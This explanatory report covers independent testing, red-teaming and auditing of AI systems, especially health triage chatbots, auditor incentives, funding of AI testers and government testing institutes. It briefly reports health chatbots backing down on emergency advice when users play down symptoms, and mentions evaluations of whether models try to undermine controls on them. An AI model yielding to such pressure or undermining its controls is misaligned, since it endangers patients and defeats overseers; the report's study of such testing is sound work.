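# Independent Testing and Red-Teaming of AI Systems: The Roles of Regulators and Professional Bodies

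## What does independent testing of an AI system involve?

Independent testing of an AI system is testing by people who neither built it nor profit if it passes. University researchers, private testing firms, government institutes and sometimes a regulator's own staff do this work. It is meant to give outsiders such as patients, customers, insurers and courts grounds to believe or doubt a company's claims about its product. The field is young and its vocabulary is unsettled. *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a survey for the US civil-liberties group Center for Democracy & Technology, found people using "auditing", "red-teaming", "evaluation" and "assurance" interchangeably.

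A model is the general trained system, such as a large language model, and an application is a product built on it for a particular use. A developer builds the model or the application, and a deployer, such as a hospital or bank, puts it to use. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models, and laws usually define them by the amount of computation used to train them.

Suppose a hospital group offers patients a chatbot that tells them how urgently they need care. A patient types in symptoms, and the chatbot recommends staying at home, seeing a doctor in the next few weeks, seeing one within 48 hours, or going to the emergency department now. Clinicians use the term triage for sorting patients by urgency. Under-triage means advising too little urgency, and over-triage means advising too much. A software company built the chatbot on a frontier model from a large AI developer,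 and nurses see its recommendation when the patient rings or turns up. Similar products already exist, including ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for such chatbots, cites a survey in which 41% of people who get health information from AI said a major reason was to look things up before deciding whether to see a provider.

### Kinds of work and the evidence each gives

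ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international standard for this vocabulary, defines testing as determining one or more characteristics of a thing according to a procedure. The output is usually a measurement. For *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues wrote 60 short patient cases. Three physicians set the correct level of urgency for each, and the team ran every case in 16 variants. In 33 of its 64 responses to clear emergencies (52%), ChatGPT Health recommended less urgent care than the physicians had judged necessary. Those 64 responses came from only four cases covering two conditions, asthma attacks and a dangerous complication of diabetes, and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors.

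A figure like 52% depends on the test procedure as well as the product. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave several models a new asthma case and changed only the form of the answer. When Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had to reply with a letter from A to D, it chose the emergency option in 0 of 25 runs. When it replied in its own words, it recommended emergency care in all 25. Two Claude models got 25 out of 25 either way. On the original four emergency vignettes, the effect reversed: under-triage was 17% with the exam-style prompt and 50% with free text. Every free-text answer counted as under-triage advised seeing a doctor the same day, which the scorers had placed one level below an emergency. A test report is therefore very hard to interpret if it omits the wording of the questions or the scoring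 rule. Fraile Navarro and colleagues had no access to ChatGPT Health itself, so they neither confirmed nor refuted the 52%.

Red-teaming is testing in which people deliberately try to make a system fail or cause harm. It typically produces an example of a failure, such as a transcript in which a chatbot talks someone out of calling an ambulance. The example proves that the failure can happen but gives little idea of how often. If the red team finds nothing, the system may be robust, or the team may have lacked time or skill. Bogen points out that organisations use the word for two jobs that need different people. The first is discovering unforeseen harms, which takes a broad mix of testers who are free to choose what they try. The second is checking whether a particular safeguard works, which takes specialists and perhaps a fixed protocol for counting failures.

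An audit is a check of a system or organisation against criteria stated beforehand, ending in a written finding. For the triage chatbot, one criterion might be that the hospital reviews every missed emergency within a week, and the evidence would be logs and minutes. The hospital could therefore pass the audit while the chatbot gives bad advice, if no criterion covers the advice.

Certification is a formal statement by a third party that a product, process or person meets a standard. A buyer can rely on it without reading the test report, though ISO/IEC note that it gives no legal guarantee by itself. The issuer can suspend or withdraw it. Accreditation is a formal statement by an authority that a tester or certifier is competent to do its work. It is evidence about the tester or certifier, not about any particular chatbot. Assurance is the general term for practices that give others well-founded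 confidence in a system.

Who does the testing matters as much as what they do. If the software company tests its own chatbot, that is first-party testing. If the hospital tests it before buying, that is second-party testing, because the hospital has an interest as a user. A university team with no stake on either side does third-party testing. Under the ISO/IEC definitions, an outside consultant whom the company controls still counts as a first party, and product regulators count as second parties because they act for users. A regulator's test can still be independent in the sense that matters here, because the regulator did not build the product and gains nothing if it passes.

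### What a test of the model misses

*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) is a typical model-level test. Each trial paired one chatbot with one of 112 vignettes. The chatbot received a single message, with a median length of 564 words, containing every fact it needed, along with instructions defining the four levels of urgency. The design is easy to repeat and allows a fair comparison between models, but few frightened patients write such long, well-ordered messages.

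Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested language models on medical scenarios both directly and with real people using them. They gave the scenarios to 1,298 members of the British public and randomly assigned most of them a chatbot to consult. Given the full scenario directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models managed less than 34.5% and 44.2%, no better than a control group who used whatever they would normally use at home. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's opening message left out information the model needed. Two users described the same kind of brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. The models (GPT-4o,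 Llama 3 and Command R+) are old now and newer ones may well ask better questions, so the percentages are a poor guide to current products, though the gap between the two ways of testing is harder to dismiss.

Patients also argue with the advice they get. *SIM-UT* (Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues, 2026) tested three health chatbots in use on WhatsApp in India, South Africa and Kenya by having a language model play local users, with their languages, money worries and habits of speech, for up to ten turns. The chatbots recognised emergencies at the start but backed down when the user played the symptoms down, a failure that a single-message test cannot detect. One agreed that a mother could wait until morning with a child who had an ear infection, a bad headache and sensitivity to light. The study is not independent testing in the strict sense, since its lead authors work for a testing company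 and others come from the organisations behind the chatbots. Simulated patients can expose a failure, but when Bean and colleagues replaced their human participants with simulated ones, the results were better than the human results and only weakly correlated with them, so simulation is a poor way to estimate how many real patients would meet that failure.

Vignettes also usually don't specify a location, although the right advice depends on which clinic is open, who may refer whom, and what number to ring. In one conversation in the British study, a model offered a partial US phone number and Australia's emergency line. Local rules can disrupt even a supervised trial. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), a study at a primary care clinic, reports that one remote appointment fell through because the patient was outside Massachusetts, which state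 law did not allow.

Independent testing also involves the nurses and doctors who read the output. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians to answer dermatology questions alone and then again after seeing an AI answer with its sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in cases where the physician had been right and the AI was wrong, physicians who thought a source supported the AI kept their own answer in only 8 of 23 cases, compared with 23 of 25 for those who saw no support in the sources. The counts are small and the task was not triage, but a nurse reading a confident, well-referenced recommendation faces similar pressure to accept it, and testing the model alone would not measure that effect.

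Only using an AI system in practice can show whether it makes patients healthier. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial with 9,691 patients at 16 Kenyan facilities, where some clinical officers had AI advice and others did not. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group, and the difference was not significant after adjustment.

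Model-level tests are still necessary. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for third-party checks on the largest developers, argues that an audit of a company building on a frontier model is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model. A hospital using a chatbot built on such a model, for example, cannot see how the developer trained it, and an update may change the chatbot's behaviour overnight. *Frontier AI Auditing* also accepts that particular deployments need their own assessments.

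### One published assessment, step by step

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, set out a complete procedure for assessing an application. The team is at Carnegie Mellon University and was sponsored by the accounting firm PwC and the US standards institute NIST. They use "assurance" more narrowly than most, to mean constructive work throughout a system's life that covers both how it was built and what it does. They reserve "audit" for after-the-fact checks of results. They define "third party" loosely, as anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. Read literally, that would include colleagues from another department, whom ISO/IEC would count as first-party.

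The assessor begins by identifying a named person for each of six roles: leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end-users and people the system affects. The assessor interviews them about the system's whole life, from the original case for building it to monitoring after launch, and uses a responsibility matrix to see which stages to question each person about most closely. The assessor also collects the system's data, code, models and documents.

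The assessor then grades each item in the framework's table of good practices for each stage. Each item gets two marks, one for process and one for outcome, on a scale of lagging, basic, intermediate or industry-leading. For example, one item is whether the system fits the organisation's existing work. The process is "lagging" if the team never considered how people do the task today, and the outcome is "lagging" if the old way was better in every relevant respect.

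The final report gives the whole system one of four grades:

1. The assessor had too little access to judge.
2. Access was adequate, but the system falls short of baseline industry expectations.
3. The system meets the baseline, without evidence of best practice.
4. The system meets best practice.

Making "inadequate access" a separate grade is a good idea, because a company that withholds its records then receives a visible result instead of a blank.

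Kim and colleagues tried the procedure on two systems. The first was a tool for tagging business documents that a large private firm had already retired, and they interviewed four of the firm's employees. Leaders had pushed the project through with little evidence that it was feasible, because they wanted to show that they were doing something with AI. Nobody had properly consulted the intended users, and one designer described the result as "building something that no one was asking for". The second was a tool for allocating housing assistance that was still being tested at a public agency, where they interviewed seven people. One end-user there wanted concrete information about how the model affected the people it served but had no way to get it. Three successive teams had worked on the tool, so some of the early reasoning was hard to recover.

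These useful findings all came from interviews. The researchers didn't collect data, performance results or documentation in either case, and they interviewed nobody from the affected communities. The pilots show that the interviews can reveal organisational failures. They don't show whether the framework would catch a tool that allocates housing wrongly. For the triage chatbot, the framework would probably reveal that no one had asked the nurses what they needed, but someone would still have to run vignettes and watch real patients to fill in the outcome marks.

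The researchers also interviewed six practitioners, who mostly thought the framework was sound. Some worried that different assessors would give different grades. A lawyer at a car manufacturer said they could not "fathom any organization that I worked with" submitting to third-party assurance.

### The tasks and who can hold them

In mature industries, a single body seldom does all the testing work. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) divided audits into developing the audit, collecting the evidence and judging it, and looked at who carried out each step in nine regimes, mainly in the United States. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three steps. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body judges only the auditors. The study did not measure which arrangements work better.

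Buck, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, similarly distinguishes generating facts, for example by trying to break into a system, from analysing evidence that others have produced. Buck doubts that one organisation should do both, because the skills differ so much. Independent testing involves eight tasks when the decisions around the test itself are included.

| Task | What it settles | For the triage chatbot |
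|---|---|---|
| Setting the standard | What counts as a pass | Is "see a doctor today" a failure for a severe asthma attack? |
| Choosing the tester | Who examines the system | A medical school, a testing firm or a public institute? |
| Paying | Whose money funds the work | The software company, the hospital, an industry levy or taxpayers? |
| Granting access | What the tester may see and use | A test account only, or also real conversations and referral rules? |
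| Running the test | How the tester gathers evidence | Vignettes, red-teaming, trials with patients and nurses |
| Publishing | Who learns what | Full transcripts, a summary or just a grade? |
| Deciding what follows | Consequences of the result | Keep the chatbot, order a fix or switch it off? |
| Checking the tester | Whether the result was honest and correct | Does a second team get the same answers on a sample of cases? |

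Some of these tasks look clerical but are not. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, found under-triage rates from 2% to 17.2%, and the lowest may reflect a stricter definition that counted only harmful cases. Whoever sets the standard can change the result that much before anyone runs a test. There is an obvious conflict of interest when the company under test both chooses and pays the tester. Publishing also involves a trade-off, because a tester who promises secrecy may see more, but readers then have to take the conclusion on trust. The last task is often done as a back-check, in which someone else repeats part of the tester's work.

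A regulator does not need to hold all eight. It commissions a test when it picks the tester, writes the brief and receives the report. It coordinates when it gets several testers to use compatible methods, share results and avoid examining the same thing twice. It enforces when it attaches legal consequences to a finding, such as an order to repair the chatbot, a fine or a ban. It delegates when it lets another body do part of its work but stays responsible for that work.

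Several kinds of body can do the testing. A public testing institute, such as the UK AI Security Institute, is a government body that tests AI systems itself. A notified body is an organisation that an EU member state has designated to carry out the third-party checks that EU product law requires. An independent verification organisation (IVO) is a private tester that a government has licensed or designated to assess AI systems.

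Professional associations in medicine and law represent their professions and set standards for them, but have no legal power over products. *Multi-agent Self-triage System with Medical Flowcharts* (2025) describes a prototype triage chatbot that follows 100 flowcharts from one such association, the American Medical Association. Associations' guidelines can also help testers decide which answers to count as correct, and Ramaswamy and colleagues drew on guidance from 58 professional societies and consensus bodies for this purpose.

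A professional regulator has legal power over people. The Professional Standards Authority's *Professional healthcare regulation in the UK explained* (2018) lists the health regulators' duties as setting standards, checking training courses, keeping a register, and investigating complaints, which can lead to suspension or removal from the register. One regulator can hand part of its work to another, as has happened in some of the professions on the British government's list, *UK regulated professions and their regulators*.

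A sector regulator has legal power over an industry's products or services. For medical devices in Britain, this is the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). The General Medical Council (GMC) regulates British doctors. Its *Artificial intelligence and innovative technologies* states that approving devices is the MHRA's job, not the GMC's, but that doctors are accountable for the decisions they take with AI and must report incidents in which a device endangers someone. The Medical Council of New Zealand's *Guidance on using artificial intelligence in patient care* tells doctors to be satisfied that a tool is safe and suitable for the patient. A doctor in a busy clinic has no practical way to establish that alone, and will mostly rely on somebody else's test.

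## Does it matter who chooses and pays the tester?

In most markets for third-party audits, the audited company picks the auditor, pays the fee and can pick someone else next year. This gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. How much more lenient the reports become is hard to measure, because outsiders seldom know what an honest report would have contained. The best evidence comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where researchers could repeat the auditors' measurements.

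### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. An audit firm visits in three seasons, measures pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the factory and the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Under the original system the factory hired and paid the firm. As safeguards, audit teams had to requalify every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years running, and the regulator could strike off firms that filed false reports. Even so, regulators, auditors and factories all agreed that the results were unreliable. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000 to carry out, so some firms were evidently skipping measurements.

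Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a replacement together with the regulator. The sample was all 473 factories in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat that had to use a private audit firm. Random assignment put 233 of them in a treatment group and left 240 under the old rules. For the treatment group, the researchers changed four things:

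1. They assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept the choice.
2. The auditor's fee came from a central pool. It was a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the rate but not which visits the colleges would check.
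4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also ran back-checks at a sample of factories under the old rules, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that 93% of these factories were within the legal limit for particles in chimney gas, but the back-checks found 59% over it. The auditors' readings also bunched just below the limit. About 73% were between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% of the back-check readings. Across all pollutants, these auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit.

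The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked in both groups at the same time, and those firms reported more pollution at the treatment factories, so the improvement did not come from better firms joining the scheme. Some false reporting remained, since 39% of the auditors' particle readings in the treatment group still fell in the band just under the limit, compared with only 14% of the back-check readings.

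Pollution also fell. In a separate survey about six months after the last audits, average pollution at treatment factories was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the research network to which the economists belong, reports a 28% reduction. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. This is probably because of how the regulator enforced the limit. It threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where the reading was under one and a half times the limit. The average difference also depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings,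 the estimate fell to 0.11 standard deviations, though they had reasons to think the extreme readings were real.

The experiment cannot show which of the four changes produced the effect, because every treatment factory got all four. Two findings offer hints. Reported pollution in the treatment group jumped at the start of the second year, when accuracy began to affect auditors' pay. Audit firms that had recently been through a back-check also reported more accurately at factories that still chose and paid them under the old rules, though Duflo and colleagues call this finding tentative. They expect the changes to depend on one another. An auditor can take a higher fee without doing better work if nobody checks it, and back-checks do little if a reputation for leniency still brings in customers.

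Gujarat kept much of the design. According to 3ie (2019), which funded the study, in 2012 the regulator's leadership approved random allocation of auditors, a predetermined fee and re-checks by academic auditors, and the changes took effect in January 2015. Software now picks the auditor, so neither audit firms nor officials decide who audits whom. The factory still pays, but it can no longer choose the auditor or negotiate the fee. For an AI testing scheme, removing those powers may matter more than changing who pays.

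### The incentive as a formula

A tester gains by softening a report when

**p × V > d × L**

where *p* is the chance that an adverse report loses the client, *V* is the client's future value to the tester, *d* is the chance that someone detects the softening, and *L* is the penalty if they do.

In an invented example, a testing firm finds that a triage chatbot often sends people with severe asthma to a routine appointment. The firm could soften its report by putting this finding in an appendix. If it reports honestly, it has a 50% chance of losing future work worth £400,000 from the client, so softening the report is worth £200,000 before any penalty. The penalty for a dishonest report is £2 million if it is detected, so the firm gains by softening only if the chance of detection is below 10%. The expected penalty is £40,000 at a 2% chance of detection and £300,000 at 15%.

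A regulator that assigns testers changes the other side of the inequality. It can greatly reduce the gain from softening without needing extra inspectors. If the company has no say in who tests it next year, *p* might fall to 5% (again an invented figure). Softening would then be worth £20,000, and even a 2% chance of detection would be enough to deter it.

The Gujarat package changed nearly every term in the formula. Random assignment and central payment lowered *p*, and back-checks raised *d*. Better pay raised *L* a little, because it made the work more valuable to auditors who expected to lose it if caught. The accuracy bonus rewarded auditors directly for honesty, an incentive the formula leaves out.

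The formula also ignores the fact that a small testing firm cannot pay £2 million, so the most it can lose, *L*, is often its business. *V* includes other companies that would have hired a tester known to be easy. The formula also assumes that testers soften reports knowingly, whereas Bazerman and colleagues, whose work Duflo and colleagues discuss, argued that auditors deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial. In Gujarat, the same firms became more honest as soon as their incentives changed, which counts somewhat against the strongest version of that view. But that result may not extend to unconscious bias, which is probably harder to correct than writing down a number without taking the reading.

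### How far the result carries to AI

Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply in other sectors. AI differs from factory pollution in ways that matter for each part of the package.

A back-check in Gujarat repeated the same measurement at the same outlet by the same method, so a large gap repeated over many visits pointed to a bad auditor. Two honest testers of a chatbot can disagree completely just because one asks for a lettered answer and the other for free text, as the asthma case from Fraile Navarro and colleagues showed. A useful back-check of a chatbot test would therefore need the original prompts, the scoring rule and the exact version of the product. It could then be much cheaper than sending engineers to a factory, at least for vignettes, but repeating a trial with a thousand members of the public would be expensive.

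Testers can also soften results in subtler ways in AI. A Gujarat auditor had to invent a number, but a chatbot tester can choose easier cases, leave out patients who write poor English, or describe a serious failure as an "area for improvement". A second team that only reruns the same test will get the same reassuring answer. To raise *d*, the second team also has to question the choice of test, which is a matter of judgement that the first tester can always defend.

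Random assignment needs a pool of testers who can all do the job. Gujarat had 42 audit firms working in the first year, all certified for the same standard task, but there may be only two or three candidates for a specialised examination of an AI system. Honest reports about a chatbot would also have less effect if nothing happened to the company afterwards. The Gujarat factories cleaned up because the regulator was known to cut off their electricity.

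Finally, auditing in Gujarat was very poor before the reform. Nobody knows what share of commissioned AI tests contain a softened finding, and if it is well below the 29% found in Gujarat, the gain from reform will also be smaller. The direction of the effect carries over best. Testers respond to who hires them, and a regulator can change who does the hiring without replacing the testers.

### Accountants and credit-rating agencies

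Clients have paid their own examiners in finance for far longer than in AI, and financial reformers have mostly left that arrangement in place. Arthur Andersen, which audited the published accounts of the US energy company Enron, also earned millions of dollars from Enron in consulting fees, which made *V* in the formula enormous. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) recounts how Andersen ignored signs of fraud and how Enron's collapse then destroyed thousands of jobs and pensions.

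The US Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created a non-profit overseer, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The PCAOB decides who may audit listed companies, inspects a selection of their audits, investigates auditors and fines them. In 2003 the main US financial regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), restricted the other services that auditors could sell to the companies they audit. These measures lowered *V* and raised *d* and *L*. Three former chairmen of the SEC also wanted to require companies to change auditors periodically, but Congress did not adopt this, and companies went on choosing and paying their auditors.

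Inspection seems to have helped. Some countries refused to let the PCAOB inspect their audit firms, even those auditing companies listed in the United States, so researchers could compare foreign auditors that were open to inspection with those that were not. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, found that auditors open to inspection gave more warnings that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients' accounts also showed fewer signs of manipulated earnings. These are indirect signs of honesty, since nobody independently measured the truth as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat, and countries that admit inspectors may differ from the rest in other ways. Inspection also works only if auditors don't know in advance which files the inspectors will open. In 2019 the accounting firm KPMG paid the SEC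 a $50 million penalty, partly because senior staff had obtained leaked lists of audits due for inspection and revised the files.

Credit-rating agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay, and the borrower usually pays for the grade. Duflo and colleagues cite two studies of the effects of this arrangement. Griffin and Tang (2011) compared two teams' judgements of complex bundles of debt within a single agency. The internal surveillance team's judgements were more accurate than those of the team closer to the business, and the gap between them predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies by an agency that borrowers paid and one that investors paid. The ratings differed more when the borrower-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake, which is what the formula predicts when *V* rises.

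The reforms here were also partial. In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement with the rating agencies that required borrowers to pay upfront. An agency's fee for a rating no longer depends on the grade it gives, though that grade might still affect its fee for the next one. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no reform in force anywhere that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

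Some economists put more faith in reputation, because an auditor caught lying loses the trust that makes its signature worth buying. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that supports this view, as auditors with a better record for accuracy seemed to charge more even in Gujarat's old market. Reputation should work best where a few large firms have a lot to lose, but a few large firms already dominated US auditing and credit rating when both industries failed.

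### Ways to fund AI testers

Koivula and Tlaie want to take the choice of tester away from the developer. Frontier AI companies would pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, perhaps 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI. In July 2025, that meant roughly $10 million to $50 million for each of the top companies, similar to what a large US company pays for its financial audit. The fund, run by an independent non-profit, would select and pay the testers, set entry requirements, and rotate testers who had spent too long with one company.

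The plan's first step is a weak point. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the trade body of the largest developers, should gather the founding members and provide the first money. In a report, the Forum (2025) describes third-party assessments as something its member firms arrange "where appropriate". If contributions are voluntary, a company that dislikes the fund's choice of tester can stop paying, which puts the fund under the same pressure that a testing firm used to face. A compulsory levy avoids this but needs a law. The PCAOB is funded by such a levy, which listed companies have to pay whatever its inspectors find.

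Capital spending is also a poor basis for charging companies that build applications. The maker of a triage chatbot may own almost no hardware because it rents a frontier model, yet its chatbot could need more testing than a much more expensive system that drafts marketing copy. A fixed fee per product, graded by risk, would suit applications better and be closer to what Gujarat does now.

Charities have paid for much of the testing of frontier models so far. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) traced the money and staff of the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of testing and research organisations. Billionaires who had invested in AI companies also funded charities, those charities funded many of the testers, and people moved between the companies, charities and testers. Bak-Coleman asks how the public would react if investors in oil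 companies funded the inspectors of those companies. The argument is about structure and public trust, and Bak-Coleman does not identify a report that anyone softened, but the paper does show that a tester can refuse every developer's fee and still depend on people with a stake in the industry.

| Source of money | Who usually picks the tester | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Client fee | The company under test | The tester wants to be hired again |
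| Fixed client fee with assignment | The regulator or a lottery | Needs a pool of comparable testers |
| Voluntary pooled fund | The fund | Companies can leave or press for friendly rules |
| Compulsory levy | A public or chartered body | Needs legislation, and companies will lobby over the rate |
| Taxes | A government body | Competes with every other public budget |
| Charity | The donor or the tester | Unpredictable, and donors may hold stakes in AI |

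Of these funding sources, only client fees grow automatically with the number of products. Taxes and donations have to cover more testing as the market expands, and levy revenue grows with the amount of testing only if someone has tied the levy's rate to it.

### Access and future jobs

A developer can withhold access as well as money. Many tests of frontier models require things an ordinary customer doesn't get, such as unreleased versions, internal records or staff who will answer questions. For a research organisation, this access can be worth more than any fee, because without it there is no research to publish. *V* can therefore be large even for an unpaid tester.

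Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of California's state assembly who worked on two new laws about AI evaluators, says in Lost Coast Outpost's *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026) that evaluators told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in". Evaluators will face the same pressure under California's new law on independent verification organisations, because they sign contracts with the companies they evaluate. Her account is second-hand and she is a politician with a cause, but evaluators have little reason to say this in public.

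In November 2026 OpenAI began a pilot in which outside testers work inside the company. The testers come from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that six of its people will spend four months examining whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, which is valuable because readers can then see what the testers had no chance to examine. But Apollo has this right because OpenAI agreed to it. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

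Testers have tried to write rules for this kind of work. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from AI Evaluator Forum with more than 100 signatories, states that frontier developers should not own or govern the organisations that evaluate them, or do other significant business with them. It also states that evaluators should keep full editorial control and accept no payment or other reward that depends on their findings. These conditions would have ruled out Andersen's consulting work for Enron. The ban on contingent rewards is harder to apply to repeat invitations, because a company that does not invite a critical tester back can say it wanted different expertise, and nobody can prove otherwise.

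Individual testers' career interests can also create conflicts. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, found that the employment question in the Forum's longer independence standard covers only people who work for the developer or a direct competitor at the time of the test. It doesn't cover someone who left the company last month or is considering a job offer from it. In one assessment of Anthropic, an evaluator was discussing a job with the company, and the checklist still correctly recorded no simultaneous employment. Scientific journals commonly ask about a longer period, and *PNAS* asks about the previous 48 months.

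Ties to a competitor can bias a tester against the developer it is assessing. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire is now one of OpenAI's four assessors. If Anthropic still holds the stake, the Forum's standard would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not bar Goodfire from assessing OpenAI. Bak-Coleman points out that two American heart associations let an expert with a tie to a competing product join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations that tie affects. The same rule would be fairly easy to apply to AI testing. A complete ban on past ties would disqualify many of the few people who know how the systems work.

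Pooled funding does not secure access for testers, because the developer still decides who can test its system. Koivula and Tlaie therefore also propose a protected channel for testers to report interference, and penalties for companies that retaliate. The surest remedy is a legal right of access that the developer cannot revoke. Tests that need only an ordinary customer account depend much less on the developer's goodwill, and they reveal a good deal about many applications.

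### The case for letting clients pay

One argument for having companies pay for their own tests is that the supply of testers can then grow with demand, and the cost falls on those who profit from the product. Thousands of companies may put AI into hospitals, banks and schools, and no public testing budget is likely to keep up with them. Companies also have a reason to find a tester who understands their system, which a lottery would not take into account. Duflo and colleagues accept a version of this point. They think assignments longer than a year may be better where an auditor has to spend a long time learning a client's affairs.

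Industry money has also produced respected inspectors. After a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. It became the first of the TÜV inspection bodies, which now inspect products ranging from cars to medical devices. Koivula and Tlaie use this example to support their fund. It supports client payment nearly as well, though an inspector that also insures the boiler has its own strong reason to find defects.

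The defenders also claim that a regulator can police client-paid testers instead of replacing the payment system. The PCAOB evidence supports this, as does tentative evidence from Gujarat that back-checks improved reports even where factories still chose their auditors. But the regulator has to actually check the testers' work. Under Gujarat's old rules, auditors had to rotate and could be struck off, yet they still falsely reported 29% of readings as legal because hardly anyone checked.

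The formula gives a rough idea of how much checking is enough. The chance of detection, *d*, is the share of tests that someone repeats multiplied by the chance that a repeat exposes a softened report. At Gujarat's rate of 20%, if a repeat exposes half of the softened reports, *d* is 10%. That is the break-even point in the invented example, so to deter softening the regulator would have to repeat more tests, raise the penalty or reduce the client's power to choose. For AI, repeats may expose fewer than half, because a soft test can pass for a reasonable choice of method.

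Back-checks are affordable compared with what they protect. Duflo and colleagues put the full cost of the Gujarat reform, including cleaner equipment, at about $1,300 per factory and the benefits at about $7,300, though they call the figures far from definitive. For AI applications with a reasonable supply of testers, the Gujarat arrangement, in which the company pays a fixed fee and someone else picks the tester, looks like the better starting point. Where only two or three firms can do the work, assignment changes little because the company will meet the same testers again whoever chooses them, so the regulator has to rely on back-checks and penalties instead.

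## Can a government body do the testing itself?

When a government employs its own testers, the company under test neither chooses nor pays them. Britain and the United States each have a public testing institute. Both work mainly on frontier models, not on products such as the triage chatbot, and neither can order a company to change or withdraw anything. Both answer to politicians, and in 2026 the American institute's political superiors reportedly told it to stop publishing its results.

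### The British institute

The UK AI Security Institute, part of the government's science and technology department, started in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and changed its name in February 2025. Ministers said then that it would concentrate on serious security risks, such as cyber-attacks and AI that helps people make chemical or biological weapons, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A hospital worried that its chatbot under-triages patients who write poor English would therefore probably need to look elsewhere for help.

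The institute is well funded for its field. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts its funding at almost six times that of the American centre and its staff at more than three times. An Associated Press story published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), puts its funding at eight times the American centre's. The ratios differ because the Associated Press counts only the American centre's yearly $10 million, while Transformer adds $5 million a year from a two-year, $10 million loan. Both ratios put the British budget at roughly $80 million to $90 million a year.

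The institute's access depends on voluntary agreements. Developers let the institute's staff use new models before release, sometimes with the safeguards switched off. The staff measure what a model can do in dangerous fields, such as how much it helps a novice with laboratory work, and red-team the safeguards meant to prevent such uses. They send the findings to the developer, which decides what to fix and whether to delay the launch. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a law firm's briefing, describes this as a more institutionalised government role than the American one, although just as voluntary.

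According to Transformer, the documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published with its Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found, and none that the American centre found. This is decent evidence that the British testers are useful, but weaker evidence that the American testers are not, because the developers chose what to publish and the American centre may have reported problems privately.

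The institute also publishes research and gives away Inspect, its software for testing language models, so others can repeat or adapt its methods. In late 2024, the institute and its American counterpart published results from joint pre-release tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

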